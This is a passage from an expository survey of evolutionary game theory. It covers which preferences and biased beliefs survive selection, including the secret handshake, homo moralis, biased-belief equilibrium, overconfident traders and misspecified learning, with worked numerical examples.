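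Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya let agents have any preferences over the outcomes of a game, and the outcomes that survive are quite different from those that survive when preferences are limited.

### A model that admits every preference

The games are symmetric, with two players and a finite number of actions. An agent's type is a list of perceived payoffs, one for each pair of actions, which can be unrelated to what the agent really earns. The possible types include agents who maximise their true payoffs, altruists, agents who always choose the same action, and agents who don't care about the outcome. Agents from a large population meet at random. Each observes its opponent's type with probability p, and otherwise knows only how common each type is.

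To test whether an outcome is stable, Dekel and colleagues start from a mix of types that all earn the same material payoff and let in a small group of any other type. The residents keep playing one another as before, while the newcomers reach an equilibrium with the residents and among themselves. The outcome fails the test if the newcomers earn more than the residents in even one such equilibrium, which makes the test demanding when several equilibria are possible.

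When types are always visible, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would give each player a higher payoff if both adopted it. An efficient outcome is stable if it is also a strict equilibrium, in which a player who switched alone would get a lower payoff. When types are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with material payoffs, and every strict equilibrium is stable, however low its payoffs.

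### The secret handshake

The reason visibility leads to efficiency is easiest to see in a coordination game. Suppose two colleagues each choose between an old and a new file format. They earn 2 each if both use the old one, 3 each if both use the new one, and nothing if their formats differ.

1. Everyone uses the old format and earns 2. Nobody gains by switching alone.
2. A few agents arrive who are indifferent between all outcomes. Every action is a best reply for such an agent, so it can use the old format with residents and earn 2, as they do.
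3. When two newcomers meet, they recognise each other and use the new format, which earns them 3 each.
4. If newcomers make up a share s of the population, they earn 2 + s on average, while residents earn 2.

The newcomers earn more than the residents whatever their share of the population, but they spread slowly while they are rare because they seldom meet each other. If each type multiplies in proportion to its earnings, newcomers that start at 1 per cent of the population need about 210 generations to reach half of it. The residents' preferences cannot prevent this, because the newcomers treat residents exactly as residents treat each other. Once everyone uses the new format, no entrant can gain the same advantage, because nobody can earn more than 3.

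Arthur Robson described this kind of invasion in 1990 in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, whose subtitle gave it the name "secret handshake". His mutants carry a signal that doesn't lower their fitness, and they check whether their opponent carries it too. In Dekel and colleagues' model, the preference itself is the signal, so no agent can fake it.

Faking the signal does no harm in the format game, where an agent that signalled and then used the old format would earn nothing from the others, but it matters when cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff. Suppose that two agents start with 2 each, and each can do the other a favour that takes 1 from its own payoff and adds 3 to the other's. They end with 4 each if both help and 2 each if neither does. If only one helps, it ends with 1 and the other with 5. Signallers who help one another can displace a population of refusers, but a mutant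 that signals and then refuses will earn 5 from each helper it meets.

If preferences are visible, a suitable type can keep such cheats out. One such type is willing to help anyone certain to help in return, and prefers to refuse everyone else. Two agents of this type can earn 4 each when they meet, while an entrant that might refuse is refused and earns at most 2. Dekel and colleagues find that in games with two actions, any single action that is efficient can be stable in this way, even if it isn't an equilibrium of the material game. An accurate maximiser would refuse even someone certain to help, so the agents who sustain mutual help are not accurate maximisers.

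### How much recognition a handshake needs

Dekel and colleagues also show that, when everyone takes the same action, a stable outcome must still be efficient if types are almost always visible, and must still be a Nash equilibrium if they are almost never visible. But an inefficient strict equilibrium, which is stable when types are completely hidden, may become unstable once agents have any chance of observing each other's types.

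The two games show when this happens. Suppose that each newcomer recognises another newcomer with probability p, independently of whether the other recognises it, and treats everyone it doesn't recognise as a resident. In the format game, two newcomers then earn 3 if both recognise each other, 2 if neither does, and nothing if only one does. Their average is 3p² + 2(1 − p)², which exceeds 2 only if p is above 4/5. Below that threshold, newcomers lose more from mismatches than they gain from the new format.

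In the favour game, a newcomer that recognises another gives up 1 to provide the other with 3, whether or not the other does the same. Two newcomers each earn 2 + 2p on average, which is more than 2 whenever p is above zero. So even newcomers that recognise each other in only one meeting in a hundred can invade a population that refuses to help, although refusal is a strict equilibrium.

A rare but perfect view of the opponent's preferences is different from a frequent but vague one. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that all strict equilibria are stable when the signal is almost uninformative, no matter how often agents receive it. Newcomers who act on a vague signal will mistakenly do many favours for residents, and while newcomers are rare, they lose more from these mistakes than they gain from each other.

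### What becomes of the optimists

In the linear example with α = 1 and b = 1/2, the surviving optimists choose an effort of 0.421 and earn 0.155 each. If both agents in a pair chose 0.333, they would earn 0.167 each. The optimists seem open to the same kind of invasion, although the theorem does not apply directly because it covers only games with finitely many actions, and these agents can choose any level of effort.

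An agent might want only to match its opponent's choice, with a perceived payoff of −(xᵢ − xⱼ)². When this copier meets an optimist, both choose 0.421, the only level that is the optimist's best reply to itself. The copier therefore earns 0.155, exactly what an optimist would earn against another optimist. Two copiers are in equilibrium at any level they share. If they settle on 0.333, each earns 0.167, which is 7 per cent more than either type earns against an optimist.

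Heifetz and colleagues rule out such entrants by assuming that each pair of types has exactly one equilibrium. No handshake in this game could satisfy that assumption. An optimist's opponent earns 0.155 only by choosing 0.421, so an entrant that matches the residents' earnings must regard 0.421 as a best reply to 0.421. If its preferences depend only on the two actions, two such entrants could also settle on 0.421 with each other, so the pair has at least two equilibria, the residents' and the better one. The results about optimists and efficiency are consistent because they describe populations with different possible entrants.

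The copiers' advantage depends on which equilibrium they reach with each other. If they settled on 0.421, they would gain nothing, and if they settled on 0.5, they would earn only 0.125. The stability test of Dekel and colleagues shows only that entrants who coordinate well could invade a population, not that they will.

Copiers can invade accurate maximisers in the same way, because two realists choose 0.4 and earn 0.160, which is also less than 0.167. Accurate agents are safer where the efficient outcome is a strict equilibrium, as with the new format. In the linear example, allowing any preference to enter undermines specifically the prediction of mild optimism.

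"Any preference" here still excludes preferences that depend on the opponent's type, because these agents care about actions and not about whom they face. Suppose instead that residents in the format game use the old format with each other but want every other type to earn as little as possible. A resident then tries to choose the format that an entrant does not, so the entrant earns at most 1.2 on average from a resident, whatever the entrant's preferences. Residents earn 2 from one another, so a small group of entrants cannot displace them, and the inefficient format survives.

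### Altruists who solve only some dilemmas

A recent model shows that the outcome can still depend heavily on which preferences are allowed to enter. Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, simulate 10,000 agents who inherit a degree of altruism between 0 and 1. An agent's perceived payoff is a weighted average of its own material payoff and its opponent's, with its altruism as the weight on the opponent's. All agents start out selfish and can see each other's altruism perfectly.

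One of the games is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same structure as the favour game. An agent earns 5 by defecting on a cooperator, who gets 0. Two defectors earn 1 each and two cooperators earn R each, where R is less than 5. Cooperation evolves if R is above 4.

At R = 4.5, for example, an agent with altruism above 0.1 prefers to cooperate with a cooperator, and one with altruism below 0.2 prefers to defect against a defector. Agents between these values are conditional cooperators. Their moderate altruism makes reciprocating their best reply, even though they weren't programmed to reciprocate.

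The population keeps changing. Conditional cooperators sometimes withhold cooperation from each other, so unconditional cooperators earn more and multiply. Defectors then spread by exploiting the unconditional cooperators, until conditional cooperators recover because they cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In the Stag Hunt, however, a coordination game in which mutual cooperation pays best, the population ends up with only cooperators.

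Salahshour and Couzin's results for the Prisoner's Dilemma are less favourable than their claim that their agents solve all the known strategic problems of games with two players and two actions. If R is 3, an agent needs altruism above 0.4 to cooperate with a cooperator, but any agent with altruism above 0.2 also cooperates with defectors. No degree of altruism produces a conditional cooperator, and defectors take over.

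Mutual cooperation is still efficient at R = 3, so by Dekel and colleagues' theorem it is the only outcome that could be stable if every preference could enter. The type that helps only certain helpers would sustain it, but that type isn't an altruist of any degree. Salahshour and Couzin acknowledge that they assume perfect information and study only symmetric games with two actions. Their scale of altruism also leaves out spite, as Bester and Güth's did.

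### When like meets like unseen

Agents must recognise their own kind to use a handshake, but assortative matching can pair them with their own kind even without recognition. Alger and Weibull model this case and place almost no restriction on the preferences that can enter.

They describe the matching by an index k, which in a population with very few entrants is the probability that an entrant meets another entrant. It is 0 when agents meet at random and 1 when each type meets only itself. If residents choose y and entrants choose x, a rare entrant earns on average

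(1 − k)π(x, y) + kπ(x, x).

Suppose the residents have this expression as their perceived payoff, and y is their only best reply to y. Any entrant that acts differently then earns less than they do, because the residents already choose what would be best for a rare entrant. Alger and Weibull call an agent with such preferences *homo moralis*. The first term of the expression is the agent's material payoff, and the second is what it would earn if its opponent acted as it does. The weight k on the second term is the agent's degree of morality, which selection makes equal to the index of matching.

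Unlike an altruist, this agent gives no weight to what its opponent earns. Alger and Weibull compare its moral motive to Immanuel Kant's rule that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. In the linear example with α = 1 and b = 1/2, two such agents each choose 1/(2.5 + 0.5k):

| Index of matching, k | Effort | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.160 |
| 0.25 | 0.381 | 0.163 |
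| 0.5 | 0.364 | 0.165 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.167 |

With random matching, the agents behave like realists. As matching becomes more assortative, they show more restraint, but they reach the efficient level only when every agent is always matched with its own type.

Types that behave just like *homo moralis* can coexist with it, so the result predicts behaviour better than it predicts motives. When one agent's action does not affect the other's payoff, selfish and moral agents act alike, and selfishness can survive however agents are matched.

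*Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to the theorem and a way to repair it. The theorem also fails if agents can play mixed equilibria, in which they choose between actions at random, or can coordinate on different actions. If a stable preference exists when mixed equilibria are allowed, it leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism. The general form of the preference is therefore less certain than the finding that assortative matching undermines selfishness.

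Alger and Weibull's 2018 survey, *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, also finds that material self-interest prevails only when types are hidden and a large population mixes at random. But their own model takes the pattern of meetings as given. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) argues that the indirect approach remains incomplete until it accounts for how preferences affect who meets whom.

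### When it costs something to think

All these models let agents work out their best reply to every opponent without penalty. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by Anthony DiGiovanni, Nicolas Macé and Jesse Clifton, drops this assumption and has two kinds of agent compete. One kind maximises a perceived payoff that gives a positive or negative weight to the opponent's earnings, and the other always takes the same action, which its opponents know.

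In the linear example, the spiteful agents, who give a weight of −0.2 to their rival's payoff, choose 0.417 and earn 0.156. An agent that always chooses 0.417 earns the same against them as against its own kind, so they cannot drive it out. If thinking does not reduce payoffs, neither population is evolutionarily stable in the strict sense, because agents of the other kind can join it.

Suppose next that working out a reply slightly lowers an agent's payoff. The agent fixed on 0.417 avoids this loss and now earns more than the spiteful agents. But once most agents have a fixed action, nobody responds to anyone else's type, so commitment no longer helps. The best action against 0.417 is 0.396, so agents fixed on slightly less effort can spread. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, whatever the size of the loss, the only stable strategy in a single game is to take the action that accurate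 maximisers would choose in equilibrium, here 0.4, without calculating it.

Agents that maximise a perceived payoff can gain an advantage over agents with fixed actions when they play several games. An agent with fixed actions has to learn a separate action for each game or use the same one where it fits badly. An agent that maximises a perceived payoff can use a single weight on others' earnings in every game. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulate populations of ten agents playing two versions of the linear game, and penalise each agent for every number it has to store.

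In one experiment, effort harms the other agent in one game and helps it equally in the other (b = 1/2 and b = −1/2). With no penalty for storage, fixed actions win for most of the tested frequencies of the two games. With a penalty of 0.0015 per stored number, agents who care about each other's payoffs take over at all of these frequencies. If agents play the two games equally often, altruism evolves. When the two games are nearly identical, a single fixed action works for both and wins again.

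A penalty of 0.0015 is about 0.5% of accurate agents' average payoff across the two games, but it is 150 times the simulation's penalty for working out replies. DiGiovanni and colleagues concede that this ratio might look unrealistically large. They argue that an agent develops a general way of deciding only once, while it has to learn each special rule separately and recognise when to use it. That is plausible, but they have no measurements to support either penalty, so the simulations show that concern for others can return across many games without showing that it usually does.

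Complexity also counts against the secret handshake, because an agent that plays different equilibria with different opponents needs a more elaborate strategy. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that if the added complexity lowers fitness at all, a few such agents cannot invade a population fixed on the equilibrium action of a single game. They conjecture that a similar result holds across several games.

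The protection works only against small groups of newcomers. In the format game, newcomers who make up a share s of the population and bear a payoff penalty c earn 2 + s − c on average, compared with 2 for agents fixed on the old format. If the penalty is 0.02, newcomers die out if they start at 1 per cent of the population but spread if they start at 3 per cent.

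## Which other false beliefs can pay?

The optimists described so far misjudge the return to their own effort. An agent can also be wrong about what its opponent is doing, how its customers will respond, or how much to trust its own information. Like optimism, these errors can raise the agent's payoff because of how a rival responds to them.

### Misreading the opponent

In *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, Heller and Winter (2020) study agents who know their own payoffs but have distorted beliefs about their opponent's actions. If the opponent chooses s, the agent believes the opponent has chosen ψ(s), where ψ is the agent's distortion function. An accurate agent has ψ(s) = s, while an agent with a blind belief expects the same action whatever the opponent does. Because ψ covers every action the opponent might take, it also determines how the agent reacts when the opponent changes action.

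A biased-belief equilibrium meets two conditions:

1. Each agent's action is a best reply to what it believes the other is doing, so sᵢ maximises πᵢ(sᵢ, ψᵢ(sⱼ)).
2. The distortions are best replies to each other. If one agent had a different distortion, the pair would reach a new equilibrium in which that agent earned no more than before.

If several new equilibria are possible, the second condition needs to hold in only one plausible equilibrium. An equilibrium is implausible if the opponent changes its action without perceiving any change and without needing to. In a strong biased-belief equilibrium, the condition must hold in every new equilibrium. Heller and Winter show that this strong version is equivalent to the stability test of Dekel and colleagues, adapted to beliefs.

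The theory also requires distortions to be monotone, meaning that the perceived action never falls when the true action rises. An agent can misjudge the size of a change but not its direction. Without monotonicity and the exclusion of implausible equilibria, the theory would predict very little, because in large classes of games almost any pair of actions would be stable, as long as each was a best reply to some strategy of the other agent and neither agent earned less than a fairly low minimum.

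In Heller and Winter's evolutionary interpretation, agents recognise newcomers with a different distortion and gradually adapt to their behaviour without needing to know their beliefs. The results still hold if agents recognise newcomers in nearly every meeting. The newcomers must keep their belief, which Heller and Winter suggest people may do by reading only partisan newspapers, following an ideology, or being naive by temperament.

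### Two shops on one street

One example concerns price competition. Two shops stand at opposite ends of a street one unit long, with customers spread evenly between them. Each customer buys one item from the shop that is cheaper after adding a travel cost of 1 per unit of distance. If a shop charges p and its rival charges r, it serves a share (1 + r − p)/2 of the customers. Stock costs nothing, and no price can exceed 3. The best reply to r is (r + 1)/2, so two shops with accurate beliefs both charge 1 and earn 0.5 each.

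Now suppose that when a shop's rival charges a price r between 0.5 and 2, the shop believes the rival is charging 2r − 1. It perceives any higher price as 3 and any lower price as 0. The best reply to 2r − 1 is r, so the shop matches its rival's price without intending to. Two such shops can both charge 2, each believing that the other charges 3, and earn 1 each.

An accurate shop facing this rival would like to charge 1.5, which would earn 1.125 if the rival stayed at 2. But the rival would match the lower price, and each would earn 0.75. The accurate shop would then undercut again, until both charged 1 and earned 0.5 each. Charging more than 2 would not help either, because the rival perceives any such price as 3 and stays at 2. The accurate shop would earn only 0.625 at a price of 2.5.

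However, two price-matchers are in equilibrium at any shared price from 0.5 to 2, and their beliefs do not lead them to 2 in particular. Two copiers are likewise in equilibrium at any shared level of effort. A simpler error removes this problem. Suppose each shop believes its rival charges 1 more than it really does, up to the limit of 3. Two such shops have only one equilibrium, at a price of 2. An accurate shop facing one of them would charge 1.33 and earn 0.89, and no belief would earn a shop more than 1 against such a rival.

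Each shop still has plenty of evidence against its belief. It expects to serve the whole street and earn 2, but serves half the street and earns 1.

### Where wishful thinking is stable

Heller and Winter say that an agent engages in wishful thinking if it believes its opponent is acting more favourably towards it than it really is. Pessimism is the opposite error. To compare games, they measure each action so that more of it helps the opponent. In the street example, that means a higher price, and on the lake it means fewer hours. Their main results apply to agents that are not at the limit of their possible actions:

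| How the actions interact | Stable belief | What agents do, compared with an accurate best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic complements | Wishful | Both help at least as much |
| Strategic substitutes | Wishful | Both help at most as much |
| Complements for one agent, substitutes for the other | Pessimistic | The first helps at most as much, the second at least as much |

Accurate beliefs are a borderline case in each row.

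The fishing crews' hours are strategic substitutes. A crew that believes its rival is not fishing will fish six hours, as a Stackelberg leader would, and it gains if the rival's beliefs are accurate. But if both crews hold this belief, both fish six hours and neither catches anything, so the belief cannot be stable for both. When both crews fish equally long, the stable outcomes range from 4 to about 5.1 hours each. At the upper end, each crew believes the other fishes only 1.8 hours, and each lands 9 kilos. Every stable outcome on the lake except the one with accurate beliefs lowers the joint catch, whereas the errors in the street example raise the shops' joint earnings.

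A mild error about the opponent can lead to the same behaviour as an error about one's own returns. A crew that underestimates its rival's fishing time by 2.4 hours and a crew that overestimates the hourly catch by 2.4 kilos both maximise (14.4 − x − y)x. In the shared garden, even pessimism and wishful thinking can lead to the same behaviour. The pessimistic neighbour, who undervalued their own work, put in 1.67 hours. A wishful thinker who values their own work correctly but overestimates the other's working time by half an hour will also put in 1.67 hours. Whether selection favours optimism in a game therefore depends on which belief can vary.

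The advertising contest between a low-cost and a high-cost firm belongs in the last row of the table, at least near its equilibrium. If each firm overestimates how much the other advertises, the low-cost firm advertises more and the high-cost firm less, and each change leads the other firm to advertise less.

Heller and Winter give another example, in which two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ, and for player 2 it is the reverse. Choosing heads also adds 3 to the other player's payoff. Accurate players choose heads half the time and earn 1.5 each on average. But both can choose heads three quarters of the time if each pessimistically believes that the other does so only half the time, because this belief leaves them indifferent between heads and tails. Player 1 then earns 2.5 on average and player 2 earns 2, so both do better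 than accurate players.

Heller and Winter consider this mixed kind of game less common than the others, so they predict that wishful thinking is more common than pessimism. They give examples of each kind of game but do not measure how often people face them.

### Accurate beliefs that do not respond

Accurate beliefs can also be stable, depending on how the agent reacts to surprises. Two accurate crews that respond to each other's hours are vulnerable to a crew that fishes six hours, because its rival fishes less in response. Suppose instead that each crew believes the other will fish four hours, whatever it actually does. If a newcomer fishes six hours, its rival still fishes four, and the newcomer lands 12 kilos instead of the 16 it would land by fishing four. The residents' belief is true as long as every crew fishes four hours, and it protects them from the newcomer because they don't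 update it.

Heller and Winter prove that any Nash equilibrium can be stable in this way. They also find that every game has an equilibrium between a stubborn agent, whose blind belief makes it act like a Stackelberg leader, and an accurate agent, which responds correctly. Accuracy is the best policy towards an agent that cannot be influenced. On the lake, the accurate crew cannot improve on its three hours by becoming biased, because nothing it does will change its rival's hours.

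Beliefs about the opponent have no effect when one action is best whatever the opponent does. Defection therefore remains the only stable outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma when players differ only in these beliefs. Dekel and colleagues found that cooperation can be stable when players can see each other's preferences and any preference can enter the population, because a preference can make an agent want to cooperate. Heller and Winter note that a small change to the game can also make cooperation stable under biased beliefs. This can happen if players have a third option, withdrawing, that does as well as defecting against some actions and worse against others, and makes cooperation the best reply to at least one action. In zero-sum games, biased beliefs never change the players' equilibrium payoffs.

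### Misreading what one's own action causes

*Naive analytics* (Berman and Heller, 2025) studies firms that rely on algorithms to estimate how demand responds to their decisions. Each firm chooses what seems optimal given its algorithm's estimate. The estimates may be biased, and in equilibrium each firm's bias is a best reply to the other firms' biases. The algorithms in this equilibrium overestimate the effect of advertising, so firms spend too much on it. Firms that compete on price also underestimate how many sales they would lose by raising prices, so they charge too much.

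This example illustrates the mechanism with numbers that are not from the article. Two bakeries each sell 12 − p + 0.8r cakes a day, where p is the bakery's own price in euros and r is its rival's. Ingredients are free. If both estimate demand correctly, each charges 10 euros, sells 10 cakes and earns 100 euros a day.

Now suppose each bakery's algorithm estimates that raising its price by one euro loses 0.6 of a sale, when it really loses one. Each bakery then charges 15 euros, sells 9 cakes and earns 135 euros. The price looks right to each bakery because charging one euro more would bring in about 9 euros from the cakes still sold but, by its estimate, lose about 0.6 × 15 = 9 euros in sales.

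If the rival kept its price at 15 euros, a bakery with an accurate algorithm would cut its own to 12 euros and earn 144 euros. But the rival cuts its price too, and once prices settle, the accurate bakery charges 11.25 euros and earns 126.6 euros, less than it would have earned with the biased estimate. The rival needs to see only the bakery's public price and doesn't need to know anything about its algorithm.

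The figure of 0.6 is too low for a price change while the rival's price stays the same, but it is correct once the rival has reacted. When one bakery raises its price by a euro, a rival with the biased algorithm raises its own by 50 cents. This returns 0.4 of a sale to the first bakery, for a net loss of 0.6. The biased bakery therefore sets the price it would choose if it foresaw its rival's reaction.

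A simple analysis of sales data could produce the same error. If a bakery changes its price from time to time and its rival matches half of each change, the bakery's records will show sales falling by 0.6 for each euro it adds to its price. An algorithm that leaves out the rival's price will treat this whole fall as the effect of the bakery's own price. Other gaps in the data can bias the estimated effect of advertising. A toy shop that advertises mainly before Christmas, for example, may credit its advertisements with sales it would have made anyway.

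An error raises profit only if it is a suitable size. Against an accurate rival, a bakery that estimates the loss at 0.6 of a sale per euro earns 103.4 euros, slightly more than the 100 it would earn with a correct estimate. One that estimates the loss at 0.2 charges 19 euros and earns only 73.

In Berman and Heller's model, both firms earn more than they would in the Nash equilibrium when their decisions are strategic complements, as the bakeries' prices are, and less when their decisions are strategic substitutes.

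Advertising can follow the second pattern. Suppose x units of advertising cost a firm x² euros and bring it (28 − 0.8y)x euros in extra sales, where y is the number of units its rival buys. Two firms with accurate estimates of advertising's effect each buy 10 units and earn 100 euros. The estimate that is stable when both firms hold it is a quarter too high. A firm with this estimate earns 103.4 euros against an accurate rival, because the rival responds by buying less. When both firms have it, each buys 11.7 units and earns 81.7 euros.

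Berman and Heller point out that the firms studied overestimate the effect of advertising. This fits their model, but firms could make this mistake simply because causal effects are hard to measure, whether or not the mistake benefits them.

### Overrating one's own information

*Overconfidence and Market Performance*, an experimental study of asset markets, contrasts the argument from competition, which it traces to Alchian, with models in which overconfident traders thrive. In one such model, from *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree* (Kyle and Wang, 1997), there are two informed traders, and an overconfident one may earn more than a rational rival and more than it would earn if it were rational. Overconfidence acts as a commitment, as in competition between two firms that choose quantities. *On the Impacts of Overconfidence under Information Diversity* describes it as a commitment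 to trade more.

A simplified market shows when this can happen. Suppose two traders read the same report, which suggests that a share is worth 20 euros more than its price. Such reports are unreliable. On average, the true gap is only 60 per cent of what they suggest, so an accurate trader expects a gap of 12 euros. Each thousand shares that either trader buys raises the price by one euro. If one trader buys x thousand shares and the other y thousand, the first earns (12 − x − y)x thousand euros on average, the same formula as for the fishing crews' catch.

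Two accurate traders earn 16,000 euros each. Suppose one trader believes the true gap is 70 per cent of what the report suggests, and the other knows this. The overconfident trader expects a gap of 14 euros, which puts it in the same position as the crew that overestimated the hourly catch by 2 kilos. It buys more, its accurate rival buys less, and the overconfident trader earns 17,800 euros.

Overconfidence about information makes this trader react too strongly to both good and bad news, which is different from being generally optimistic about the share. If the report had been equally bad news, the trader would have sold more than a trader with accurate beliefs.

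In this market, an overconfident trader earns more than its accurate rival if the gap it expects is less than twice the true average. To earn more than it would by being accurate, it must expect a gap less than one and a half times the true average. A trader who treats the report as certain expects a gap of 20 euros when the true average is 12. It earns 12,400 euros, about seven times as much as its accurate rival but less than the 16,000 it would earn by reading the report correctly. Comparing the trader only with its rival would therefore overstate the case for overconfidence.

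These thresholds are based on the assumption that a given order always moves the price by the same amount, but in a real market that amount can change with how traders behave. *On the Impacts of Overconfidence under Information Diversity* finds that as one group of traders becomes more overconfident, the market may become more liquid, so a given order moves the price less. Kyle and Wang also claim only that overconfidence pays under some conditions.

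They then let two investment funds choose their managers. For some parameter values, the choice is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both funds hire overconfident managers. In the simplified market, this happens if an overconfident manager puts the true gap at 72 per cent of what the report suggests. Like the two boat owners who chose optimistic captains, both funds then earn less than they would with accurate managers.

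The example also assumes that both traders accept that they disagree. The accurate trader knows how much the other trusts the report, but this doesn't change either trader's mind. *Smooth Trading with Overconfidence and Market Power* (Kyle, Obizhaeva and Wang, 2018) makes a similar assumption in a model of continuous trading, where traders agree to disagree about the precision of each other's information.

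### Who gains from the error?

The table compares the examples. Earnings are scaled so that an agent earns 100 when both sides are accurate. The error in each row is stable when both sides have it.

| Error | Holder facing an accurate rival | The accurate rival | Each agent when both err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop overrates its rival's price by 1 | 111 | 178 | 200 |
| Crew underrates its rival's hours by 2.4 | 112 | 64 | 72 |
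| Bakery underrates the sales lost to a higher price | 103 | 127 | 135 |
| Firm overrates the effect of its advertising | 103 | 77 | 82 |
| Trader overrates its information | 112 | 64 | 72 |

In all five cases, an agent that errs earns more than an accurate one would, whether its rival is accurate or also errs. Against an accurate rival, it earns more than 100.

Whether the error helps or harms the rival depends on the action it leads to. The shop and the bakery raise their prices, which sends customers to their rivals, so both sides gain. The accurate rival gains more than the mistaken agent because it attracts customers while charging less. The crew, the advertiser and the trader do more of something that harms their rivals. They gain because the rival responds by doing less, but if both sides err, both earn less than if both were accurate.

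Errors about the opponent and errors about the effects of one's own actions can each fall into either group. In this example, overrating one's information harms the rival because both traders compete for the same profit.

Heller and Winter count only the shops' profits when they describe the higher prices on the street as an improvement in social welfare. Customers buy the same amount as before at twice the price, so they pay for the shops' entire gain.

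## Do biases survive when agents learn from data?

In the linear example with α = 1 and b = 1/2, selection favours optimists who overestimate α by about 5 per cent. Each chooses an effort of 0.421 and expects to earn 0.177 a round, but earns 0.155. An optimist can easily find its mistake by adding its own effort (0.421) and half its rival's (0.211) to its return per unit of effort (0.368), which gives the true value of α, 1. It would then be a realist from the next round on. If returns also varied by chance, it would need more rounds to reach the same answer.

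The optimists survive only because they never revise their estimate of α, and the distortions that Heller and Winter study don't change either. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober 2020, revised September 2025) examines which errors can spread among agents who do learn.

### Selection among agents who learn

Each agent in their framework inherits a model, which here means a set of possible beliefs about how actions lead to results and about what opponents do. The agent can hold only beliefs from this set, and it adopts the one that best fits its own experience. It then does what seems best given that belief. Models whose holders earn higher material payoffs become more common.

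The belief that best fits the data can be false. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, but an agent's model allows only 50 per cent or 80 per cent. If the agent starts out thinking these equally likely and sees 60 heads in 100 tosses, it will put the odds that the coin is fair at more than 4,000 to 1.

The usual measure of fit is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(f/g) over all results, where f is a result's true probability and g is its probability according to the belief. The divergence is 0.020 for the belief in a fair coin and 0.105 for the other belief. R. H. Berk showed in 1966 that an agent who updates by Bayes' rule, but whose model leaves out the truth, eventually places almost all probability on the beliefs with the lowest divergence.

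He and Libgober distinguish models by what they contain:

- A correctly specified model includes the truth about every game the agent might face, and excludes nothing that opponents might do.
- A misspecified model leaves out the truth about at least one of these games, or some of the things opponents might do.
- A single-belief model contains just one belief about the game, true or false, so no evidence can change it. The optimists in the linear example have a false model of this kind.

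In equilibrium, each agent's action is the best one given its beliefs, and its beliefs fit the data that everyone's actions produce. This extends an idea of Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) shows that optimising players can settle only on behaviour that is a Berk-Nash equilibrium. It also shows that beliefs may never settle if the model is wrong. Kevin He and Jonathan Libgober assume that beliefs settle before the mix of models changes.

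A resident model is evolutionarily stable against an entrant if residents earn at least as much as entrants in every equilibrium whenever entrants are rare enough. It is fragile if residents earn less in every equilibrium. Agents can tell which group an opponent belongs to. In most of the results they also know what their opponents do, so they can be wrong only about the game itself.

### A wrong belief that fits the evidence

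He and Libgober illustrate the framework with two firms that each choose how much to produce. The numbers here are made up. The price in euros is 14 minus the firms' total output, plus a random amount that averages zero. Each unit costs 2 euros to make, so a firm that makes x units while its rival makes y earns (12 − x − y)x euros on average, the same formula as for the fishing crews' catch. Two firms with accurate perceptions each make 4 units and earn 16 euros on average.

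Suppose an entrant has a fixed belief that each extra unit lowers the price by 50 cents, when the true figure is one euro. It learns the starting price (actually 14 euros) from the market. Against an accurate rival, it ends up making 6 units while the rival makes 3, and the price averages 5 euros. The entrant infers that the starting price is 9.50 euros, because 9 units at 50 cents each would lower that to 5. Its forecast of the average price is then correct, so these sales give it no reason to doubt its belief.

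The table shows what entrants with different beliefs learn and earn against an accurate rival.

| Believed fall in price per unit | Starting price it infers | Output | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 15.9 | 3.4 | 14.7 |
| 1 (true) | 14.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.75 | 11.9 | 4.8 | 17.3 |
| 0.50 | 9.5 | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| 0.25 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 16.0 |

With the best error, the firm produces as much as a Stackelberg leader would, as the fishing crew did with the best degree of optimism. But the crew caught less than it expected every day, while this firm gets the price it expects.

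The error is still profitable once it is common. If every firm believes the figure is 50 cents, each makes 4.8 units and earns 11.5 euros. An accurate firm among them would earn only 10.2 euros.

The entrant gains because its model excludes the truth. If it considered a range of price effects that included the true one, there would be an equilibrium in which it reached the same beliefs as the residents and earned the same profit. He and Libgober conclude that, when agents know what their opponents do, a correctly specified model is never fragile against a model that allows all the same beliefs and others. An entrant can therefore reliably gain only if its model rules out some belief that the residents' model allows.

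Learning can also reverse which error is profitable. *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (He and Libgober, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, describes firms that each receive private information about demand. Some firms overestimate how similar their rival's information is to their own. If they already know how output affects the price, this error lowers their profits when firms meet at random. If they have to infer that effect from past prices, the error raises their profits. After good news, such a firm expects its rival to produce a lot. The rival produces less, so the price is higher than the firm expected, and the firm concludes that output has little effect on the price. It therefore produces more, and its rivals cut back.

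### The illusion of control

Another wrong model does just as well against accurate firms. A firm with this model believes that the price depends only on its own output. For each output, it expects the price that would result if its rival gave the best reply. With the numbers above, it expects a price of 8 euros minus half its own output. Six units then seem best whatever the rival does, and the firm earns 18 euros against an accurate rival. He and Libgober call this belief an illusion of control.

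When two such firms meet, each makes 6 units and earns nothing. If firms meet at random, those with this belief earn more on average than accurate firms only while they make up less than about 18 per cent of the population. Fragility in He and Libgober's sense therefore shows that entrants can spread while they are rare, but not that they take over.

Such illusions become more powerful when agents face several games and don't know which one they are in. In one of He and Libgober's examples, two players each have three actions, and an action succeeds with a probability that depends on both players' choices and on the game. Games A and B are equally likely, and each lasts long enough for agents to learn from their results. The table shows the probability of success against an accurate resident.

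| Agent | Game A | Game B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Illusion of control, with one belief for each game | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Fixed belief, answers the third action with the first | at most 0.10 | at most 0.55 | at most 0.325 |
| Fixed belief, answers the third action with the second | at most 0.30 | at most 0.14 | at most 0.22 |
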